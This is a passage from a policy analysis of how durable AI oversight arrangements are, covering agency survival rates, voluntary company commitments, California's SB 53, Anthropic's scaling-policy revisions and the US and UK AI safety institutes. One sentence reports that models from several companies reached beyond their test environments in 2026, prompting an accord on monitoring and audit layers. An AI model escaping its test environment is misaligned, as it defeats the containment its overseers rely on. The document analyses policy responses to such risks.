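An agency can be closed despite formal protection, as the Office of Technology Assessment was. Congress created the office in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, and the office's budget was outside the White House's normal review. The new Republican majority closed it in 1995. Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, argues that Congress chose it for closure because it had a tiny budget, low political visibility and no constituency. Some Republicans also resented its work on subjects such as health care, which they thought were outside its original task. A small AI testing office could be as vulnerable if few people outside the field would notice its closure.

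### Executive orders

Executive orders look easier to undo, since a president can revoke a predecessor's order without asking Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell employees they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in 2009.

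*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) uses survival analysis to study revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013, examining both the orders themselves and later political conditions. About a quarter of orders are ever revoked. Orders issued under divided government last longer, according to *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, a set of student notes on Knowt. One possible reason is that presidents facing a hostile Congress write more moderate orders.

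Even a change of party usually leads to few reversals at first. According to Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders*, Obama issued an average of 35 orders a year, which comes to about 280 in eight years. Donald Trump revoked eleven of them, or about 4%, when he took office in 2017.

But these rates are a poor guide to how long a controversial order will last. Many orders deal with routine business that no successor cares about, and others stay on the books after they have stopped doing anything. Some revocations are also just removals of obsolete orders rather than political reversals. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, most of them obsolete. They account for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data, and the main results are weaker without them.

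An order's survival also depends on what it does. Later research found that presidents were about 9 percentage points less likely to revoke orders that immediately moved or released government property or staff, since revoking the order would not undo the result. An order that requires companies to file reports has much less lasting effect once it is revoked.

### Laws that narrowly passed or failed

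In all these studies, durable arrangements may differ from fragile ones in ways nobody measured. A popular law survives because it is popular, so its age is weak evidence of whether passing it made a difference. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff found a way around this problem in "Persistence in Policy", whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 US state policies that were put to close referendums since 1900. Each vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%. A measure that wins 50.1% of the vote has almost the same support as one that wins 49.9%, and rain on polling day might have changed which one became law. If the measures that narrowly passed still differ decades later from those that narrowly failed, passage itself is the likely cause.

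This method is called a regression discontinuity design. If *v* is the margin above or below the threshold, the effect of passage after *t* years is

$$E(t)=\lim_{v\downarrow 0}P(\text{in force at }t\mid v)-\lim_{v\uparrow 0}P(\text{in force at }t\mid v).$$

The first term is the probability that a measure which barely passed is in force after *t* years, and the second is the same probability for a measure which barely failed.

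The gap between narrow winners and narrow losers starts at about 100 percentage points, because the winners become law and the losers do not. It is still more than 40 points after 20, 40 and 100 years. After 100 years, just under 80% of the narrow winners are in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers. Roughly two-thirds of this decline of about 60 points comes from losers that passed later, mostly in the first few decades. Repeal and other endings account for the rest.

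The pattern is similar across subjects and for left- and right-wing policies. Trivial laws that nobody bothers to repeal do not seem to explain it, since policies with larger fiscal effects persist about as well. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete makes the effect larger. Zach Freitas-Groff of Stanford IRISS notes that the result also holds for referendums abroad and legislation in Congress, although those samples are smaller. In Congress, a failed proposal often passes later in a weaker form.

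Freitas-Groff's study is the clearest available test of whether an early choice can have lasting effects. Capoccia and Kelemen wanted historians to compare successful reforms with near misses, and Freitas-Groff does this for hundreds of cases. Earlier conditions and the continuing need for a policy should be about the same whether it narrowly passed or narrowly failed, so they cannot easily explain the later difference between the two groups.

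The reason the policies persist fits Pierson's theory less well. Freitas-Groff finds no evidence that policies create their own support or that voters change their minds once a policy is in place. The best explanation is that people lose interest. A referendum takes place when an issue is unusually prominent, and afterwards the campaigners who might have reversed the result move on to other things. The early choice has a lasting effect, but there is little sign of increasing returns.

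The result is harder to apply to AI because policies that were likely to attract more attention after the vote persisted somewhat less, and public interest in AI is still growing. The study records whether a policy, or some version of it, is in force, but not whether an agency kept its staff, budget or independence, or whether new technology had made the policy useless. A law requiring tests for a type of AI model that nobody builds any more could still count as having survived. The 100-year figures come from policies of the early twentieth century, few of which regulated anything that changed as fast as AI.

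### Expiry dates and planned adaptation

If laws persist because people stop paying attention, an expiry date should help by forcing lawmakers to reconsider them. The Cato Institute complains that the federal government has no structured method for ending agencies it no longer needs. Congress does set deadlines for particular programmes, but it often renews them, as it did with the Federal Radio Commission and the Price-Anderson limit on nuclear liability. These cases cannot show how often renewal happens, because they are well known for having survived their deadlines.

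In Lewis's 2004 sample, however, 17 of the 19 temporary agencies (about 89%) had ended by 1997, compared with 59% of the others. Some had an expiry date, while others had a limited task, such as dealing with a war or an economic crisis. The Resolution Trust Corporation, for example, had a specific job to finish. The end of the task may matter more than the date in the law, and overseeing AI has no obvious point of completion.

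Congress was willing to renew one temporary presidential power for decades while it could control how presidents used it. After the Second World War, it let presidents reorganise agencies by submitting plans that took effect unless Congress objected. It extended the 1949 version eight times by 1971, and in 1977 it rewrote the terms to stop presidents from abolishing independent regulators. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which Congress had used to block plans it disliked, and the authority lapsed.

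Planned adaptation tries to make reviews of existing rules more useful. Lawmakers commit in advance to revising a rule and arrange to collect the evidence they will need. For AI, a law might set a threshold for which models need testing, require companies to report incidents and test results, and require an agency to reconsider the threshold every two years. The old rule could stay in force until a new one replaced it, so a missed deadline would not leave a gap.

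The case for setting a date to review or end a rule is strongest when a technology changes quickly and nobody knows the right rule at the start. Having enough evidence by that date matters as much as setting it, as the Institute of Medicine found when it lacked the data to design a replacement for the FDA's 510(k) route.

Reviews also have drawbacks. Companies with a direct interest in the rule will take part every time, while the public may not, and frequent changes make it harder to plan investments. A review five years after an agency's creation would also come at about the age when, according to Carpenter and Lewis, agencies are most likely to close. This timing may be desirable for a bad agency, but a good one could lose its powers before it has had time to show results. Reviewing the rules and the agency on different dates would reduce this risk.

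### What the rates imply for an AI body

Lewis's 2004 model can provide a rough estimate for a new AI body. It gives the probability that an agency is still alive after *t* years as

$$S(t)=1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-u}{1.39}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *u* is a score for the agency's design. The score starts at 2.26. A statute adds 0.49 and regulatory functions add 0.94. The median lifetime is *e* to the power *u*.

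The table assumes that an AI body behaves like an ordinary American agency created between 1946 and 1997, is not temporary, has a single head and lacks the other protections in Lewis's model. It also assumes that the body has no separate line in the federal budget, which makes little difference. The last row adds a commission with fixed terms for its members and a limit on how many can belong to one party.

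| Design | Median life | Alive after 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Testing office, executive action | 10 years | 68% | 49% | 30% | 12% |
| Testing office, statute | 16 years | 79% | 63% | 43% | 20% |
| Regulator, statute | 40 years | 93% | 84% | 69% | 44% |
| Regulatory commission, statute | Over 50 years | 98% | 95% | 87% | 69% |

On these assumptions, an office created by the executive has about an even chance of lasting ten years. If it has already survived three years, the chance rises to about 61%. Putting the same office into law raises its chance of lasting ten years by about 14 percentage points. Lewis writes that statutory agencies have an advantage of 20 to 30 points at fifty years, but the published coefficient can produce a gap of at most 14.

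These figures are imprecise. Statistical uncertainty alone puts the executive-created office's median lifespan anywhere from about 7 to 13 years, and a statute could lengthen an agency's life by as little as 15% or more than double it. Lewis also excluded research institutions, which an AI testing office partly resembles. Intense political interest in AI could make closure more likely, but presidents no longer have the reorganisation power that made some agencies in the sample easier to close.

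The table estimates how long the organisation will last, and the order or law behind it may last for a different length of time. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI, but the government's testing office survived as CAISI. A task set by statute may well outlive the office that first carries it out. If an AI testing law proved as durable as the policies that narrowly passed in Freitas-Groff's study, some version of it would have nearly an 80% chance of being in force after a century, though the original office would probably have closed long before.

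## Voluntary commitments by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

American oversight of the most capable AI models began with voluntary commitments by companies. Counts of agencies, orders and laws leave these commitments out, and nobody has to repeal them. In July 2023 seven companies agreed at the White House to test their models for dangers, guard them against theft and tell the public what the models could do. In September 2026 a different president obtained new commitments from six companies, four of which had also made the 2023 commitments.

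### The promises of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which lists eight commitments. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The remaining commitments were to let outsiders report security flaws, develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made content, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

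Voluntary commitments could start the same day, without a vote in Congress. The administration called them a first step and said it was writing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). They set no end date, so this temporary measure could last as long as Congress did not act.

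The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Read literally, it let a company behind the leaders keep releasing models without testing them. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

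### An order with a number in it

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made some of these voluntary commitments legal duties. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report their plans for training powerful models, how they protected the model weights, and the results of safety tests (Federal Register, 2023). The Commerce Department was to define which models were covered. Until it did, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

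Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if they could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that theoretical top speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}}=10^{6}\text{ seconds}\approx 11.6\text{ days}.$$

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (CGTN, 2026). That ended the reporting requirement, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody rescinded the companies' commitments.

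The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations also survived its revocation. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, had already borrowed the threshold, but covered models above it only if the computing also cost more than $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Eight months after the order was revoked, California enacted SB 53. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model by the same 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" as the order, in almost identical words.

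The Biden administration had offered this figure as a placeholder, so its reuse looks like a small case of path dependence. Legislators benefit from choosing a number that companies already know how to calculate. SB 53 also encourages reuse by directing the state's Department of Technology to consider similar thresholds elsewhere and to follow a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes. But two California bills are weak evidence of lock-in, and legislators could still change the figure easily.

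A fixed compute threshold may need revising because it tends to cover cheaper training runs as the price of computing falls. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million today and the price halves every two years, the same training run will cost $25 million in four years. SB 53 limits this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but under the final law only the legislature can.

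### Seoul and the companies' own rules

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, while the US government was writing the order. A safety framework is a developer's public policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, tied the protections it required to a model's capabilities. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to add stronger protection against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

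At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to each promise a safety framework. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates among them. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also repeats, almost item by item, the eight promises companies had made at the White House ten months earlier, but calls them "current best practices".

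In Seoul, the companies added a much more demanding promise. Each would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Some who welcomed the deal saw it as a step towards regulation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the commitments, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for regulation in each country.

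### What California put into law

Hendrycks was right about California. The legislature wrote in SB 53's opening findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some were not reporting enough. The law therefore requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects. These duties differ from the companies' earlier promises.

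| Subject | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Independent experts do part of it | Much the same | Describe how outsiders help assess risks |
| Model weights | Invest in protecting them | Much the same | Describe how the company secures them |
| Marking AI-made content | Develop watermarks or similar tools | Much the same | No duty |
| Danger thresholds | None | Set them and explain them | Describe how the company sets and assesses them |
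| Models that are too dangerous | None | Do not develop or deploy them | Describe how the company reviews risks before release |
| Serious incidents | No specific promise | No specific promise | Report them to the state within 15 days |

Most of what passed into law requires companies to describe their own practices. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the bill prescribes no particular standards, so a company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It can also change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Seoul text has a similar rule but no deadline. Once a company publishes its framework, it must comply with it, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company can therefore avoid a fine by loosening a rule and giving its reasons before it does what the old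 rule prohibited.

Legislators weakened the bill to meet opponents' objections. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while two technology industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it.

Anthropic (2026) claims some of the credit for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice, which spells out what the EU's AI Act expects of developers of the most capable models. All three require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has an interest in describing its own policy as influential, but Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also write that company frameworks served as a foundation for all three, and count 11 other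 companies that have adopted one since Anthropic did. They add that the risk reports Anthropic now publishes contain much the same information as the "Safety and Security Reports" that developers prepare under the European code. The best evidence that company frameworks influenced SB 53 is the California legislature's own finding.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues checked the 2023 commitments against what all 16 signers had made public by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what it promised, so leaks and press reports did not count.

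The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

The scores probably understate how much the companies did, and a zero does not prove that a company broke a promise. Only the promise about public reporting required the signers to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some companies with a zero also hardly develop models, so the promise was a poor fit for them.

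The scores may also overstate how much the promises achieved, because a company earned the point even if it would have done the same anyway. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and came without a monitoring system. They suggest that signers of future commitments report after six months on what they did for each one, partly so that outsiders can judge whether the promise changed anything.

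### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy contained the most demanding promise any company had made. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment after less than two and a half years.

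Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Government action had also been slower than Anthropic hoped. Some later safeguards seemed beyond the ability of any single company. The research organisation RAND had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

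Competition also mattered. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

It is debatable how binding the promise ever was. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. The clause at first applied only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to pass a threshold. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely. Many people had nevertheless understood the promise as firm, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

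The change angered critics. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argued that if the problem was that no company could stop alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, by September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing development, which partly answers that criticism.

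Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards, and it promised to keep those against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, and it published a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as non-binding. Williams and Freund came to think the change was better than a promise the company would not keep, but they note that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May, according to its own list.

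SB 53 did not prevent any of this, because Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and can change its voluntary policy without changing that document.

### The Accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Washington responded with another set of promises. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

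1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The 2023 promises covered a wide range of subjects, including watermarks and research on social harms. The Accord's four layers omit both and concentrate on a company's controls over its models and on who checks those controls. The Accord also includes a promise of independent audits, which California's legislators had dropped from SB 53 a year earlier. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 and at Seoul but did not sign the Accord.

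Trump called the Accord "morally binding", much as President Wilson had praised AT&T for volunteering in 1913. The Accord creates no legal duties, though it states that codifying the measures may eventually make sense. Basu reads it as a formal choice of self-regulation. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

The Accord came without dates. In October the government's new AI task force told the companies to report incidents, as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes. On 3 December the task force met the signers, with SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in xAI's place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

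- By 31 December 2026 it will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- It "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance, in the White House's words as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

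These commitments are more specific than most of those from 2023, and anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by New Year. The auditor's work will be harder to judge because it has no deadline for completion and the auditor reports to the company's board. Outsiders may learn little unless the company publishes the results, which would repeat the flaw that Wang and colleagues found in the first commitments.

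### A template for law, or promises that bind nobody

Research by Auld, Casovan and colleagues on ethical standards for AI offers a way to see these promises as the start of a lasting regime. They found companies and civil society groups working with governments and pushing them towards particular rules, and argue that path dependence may therefore favour some of the first standards. Anthropic's framework fits this argument well. Other companies copied the idea, governments asked for it at Seoul, and California's legislators then required something the leading developers already had. A company whose own document resembles the law has less to change than a company without one.

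The advantage to the first movers seems modest, however. SB 53 lets every developer choose its own thresholds, so a rival does not have to adopt Anthropic's. It also exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from publishing a framework, whereas a law designed to protect the leaders would burden those firms most. Auld and colleagues also expect instability, because shifting demands, dramatic events and local differences are likely to keep producing new private schemes. The Accord, which followed a run of alarming incidents, looks like one of them.

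The opposite view is that companies drop promises once they become burdensome, so the promises lock in nothing. Anthropic's promise to pause is the obvious example, and the low scores for protecting model weights may be another. Publishing a policy takes a large company little effort, whereas stopping work on a new model could make it lose its place in the market. Both views are right about part of the record, since California made publication a legal duty, but even Anthropic, which had emphasized the promise to stop more than any other company, dropped it.

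A promise that no one kept could also have a lasting effect if it made legislation seem less urgent. Sacks's reaction to the Accord suggests how this could happen, but there is no good evidence yet that Congress would otherwise have acted.

Several kinds of evidence would help separate these accounts. Drafting records could show whether legislators rejected other designs because companies already had frameworks or because companies lobbied against anything stricter. The cuts to SB 53 point towards lobbying. Researchers could also compare signers with similar companies that did not sign, before and after each set of promises. If a court or Congress removed the legal duty to publish, continued publication would show that the practice had gained support independent of the law.

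The best test of the Accord would be a case where compliance is expensive, such as an auditor finding in 2027, a week before a major release, that a company's controls do not work. If the company delays the release without any legal duty to do so, the Accord binds more than its critics think, but if it goes ahead and replaces the auditor, the critics are right.

### The five questions

California came close to adopting a stricter option with SB 1047, which passed the legislature but did not become law. It is harder to name a serious alternative to the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which the White House presented as a first step before an executive order and legislation.

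Leaving the arrangement has become somewhat harder. Companies have hired safety staff, built filters and written frameworks, and in California they now have legal duties. The auditors who start work under the Accord will have a financial interest in its survival. None of this stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because dropping such a promise saves a company money.

Several practices outlasted the administration that first asked for them, as did the 10²⁶ threshold, but their persistence is weak evidence of path dependence. The original worry about dangerous models remains, and it is still hard to get a law through Congress, so a government might well ask for voluntary commitments now even if nobody had done so in 2023.

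Voluntary commitments have constantly changed without being repealed. The Seoul summit layered frameworks on top of the White House list, and California converted a voluntary practice into a legal duty. Anthropic dropped the central promise of its policy but kept the policy's name.

Companies' and presidents' interests explain much of this about as well as early choices do. Companies generally prefer publishing documents to needing permission, and presidents of both parties could announce promises without waiting for Congress. Early choices better explain details, such as why California's law is built around a type of document that Anthropic invented and a numerical threshold from a revoked executive order.

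## Where AI safety institutes were placed

Companies' promises to test their models are more credible if outsiders can test the models too. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without the power to block a release. Britain put its institute in the science ministry, and the United States put its own in NIST, its standards agency. Three years later both were still running, but under new names. By then a White House task force under the top US intelligence official was dealing directly with several of the companies whose models the American institute tests.

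### What a host supplies

A small new office depends on its parent organisation for most of what it needs, including its legal powers. NIST cannot fine a company or stop it from selling a product, so an office inside NIST cannot either. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take companies to court, and testers who worked there could pass a bad result to its lawyers.

The host also influences how much money the office gets and whom it can hire. AI companies pay researchers several times a normal government salary, so an office that has to follow ordinary pay scales will struggle to recruit them.

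Some tests require classified information. For example, to judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, testers need to know which details would be useful, and governments classify those details. The Director of National Intelligence has access to far more of this information than NIST. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024), the director oversees 18 intelligence bodies and manages how they divide and spend the money Congress gives them.

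Professional culture is probably the hardest of these to change later. Given the same worrying result, measurement scientists in a standards office might publish their method so that another laboratory can repeat the test, while intelligence officers might classify it to protect what they have learned.

### Britain builds on a task force

In April 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a task force on advanced AI, copying the approach that had secured the country's Covid vaccines. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Its advisory board included the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

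In November, at the end of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the task force would become the AI Safety Institute. It stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was then nine months old. Its founding document stated that the institute was not a regulator.

This arrangement worked well for hiring. The prime minister's interest probably helped the institute pay more than the civil service usually does and recruit from AI companies and universities. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff.

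Other arrangements had supporters. In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel that would study advanced AI and later advise British and international regulators. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, promised a law that would turn companies' testing promises into legal duties and make the AI Safety Institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The government introduced no such bill in 2025, so a minister could still redirect the institute with an announcement.

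In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or free speech. Its research changed less than the new name suggests. The institute had studied weapons and hacking from the start, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

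### The United States chooses a standards agency

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. NIST was an obvious host because Congress had directed it in a 2020 law to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and the new order gave it more work on testing.

The main alternative was a licensing body. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the Senate for one in May, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent one in September. Only Congress could create it, but the administration could open an office in an existing agency immediately. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would have been better placed to handle secrets, although there is no public sign that the administration came close to choosing it.

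The institute dealt with this gap by working with other organizations. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn it and the British institute tested models from both companies. In November it set up a group with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others, to test models for national security risks.

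Funding was a more lasting problem. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, although Britain has far fewer frontier developers to test.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The institute stayed open after President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test for demonstrable risks, such as help with hacking and biological weapons. It would also assess foreign models and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

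This was conversion, since the office kept its place and much of its method but got a new purpose. In September 2025, for example, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The office could use testing skills the institute had developed for American models, but the results now also served the United States' competition with China.

The agreements with companies survived too. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with three more developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

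Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the new agreements cover tests before and after release, and that developers may supply models with some or all of their safeguards removed. This access is valuable because a finished model usually refuses dangerous requests, which keeps testers from seeing what it could do if somebody got around its safeguards.

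CAISI's leadership was much less stable than its agreements. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. Chris Fall, who was in charge by the time of the May agreements, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director, and other staff have left.

It also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had released neither the document nor the measures testers would use. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

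Some results should be kept secret, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could help somebody build one. But the advantage of putting the testers in NIST was that other laboratories could examine and reuse their work. If CAISI no longer publishes, NIST's culture contributes much less.

### A bill to make CAISI permanent

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish CAISI in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The authorisation would set the amount Congress may provide, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. For 2026 it had appropriated up to $10 million.

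The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but worried about damaging the bill's chances. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment that would have removed a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

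At $20 million, CAISI would have about a quarter of the British institute's budget, while $100 million would have given it a larger one. The unanimous vote therefore showed strong support for the office's existence but weaker support for its growth. It also showed that CAISI had more supporters than the Office of Technology Assessment had in 1995. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

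A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish. Lewis's survival estimates for statutory agencies give only a rough idea of how much harder, because the executive created CAISI and Congress would be confirming it later.

As Stix expected, legislators turned to an existing body and proposed doubling its funding without making it a regulator. But they might have done the same without path dependence, because a modest bill is easier to pass.

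### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump gave much of the coordination of AI policy to a new body, the "Super Intelligence Force". The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton would lead the force, which would answer to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks as members.

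The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period, which ends on about 12 February 2027. By then the Force must describe AI's risks and opportunities and settle what the federal government is responsible for. One of its aims is to prevent "overregulation", according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, as Stan notes.

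Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes how the task force divided its work. The table lists the tests that CAISI carries out.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Testing models before and after release | CAISI, under voluntary agreements |
| Warnings from companies about breaches, hacks and similar problems | A Force committee under Michael |
| Carrying out the White House Accord | A Force working group under Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross |
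| Critical infrastructure | A Force committee under Kupor |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | A Force committee under Ferguson |
| Study of AI risks | The president's science advisers, with Sacks in charge |
| Effects on workers and the economy | Reports go to the Labor Department |

The Force cannot punish a company. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. But the Force has senior members who can call on those agencies, and CAISI never had such members.

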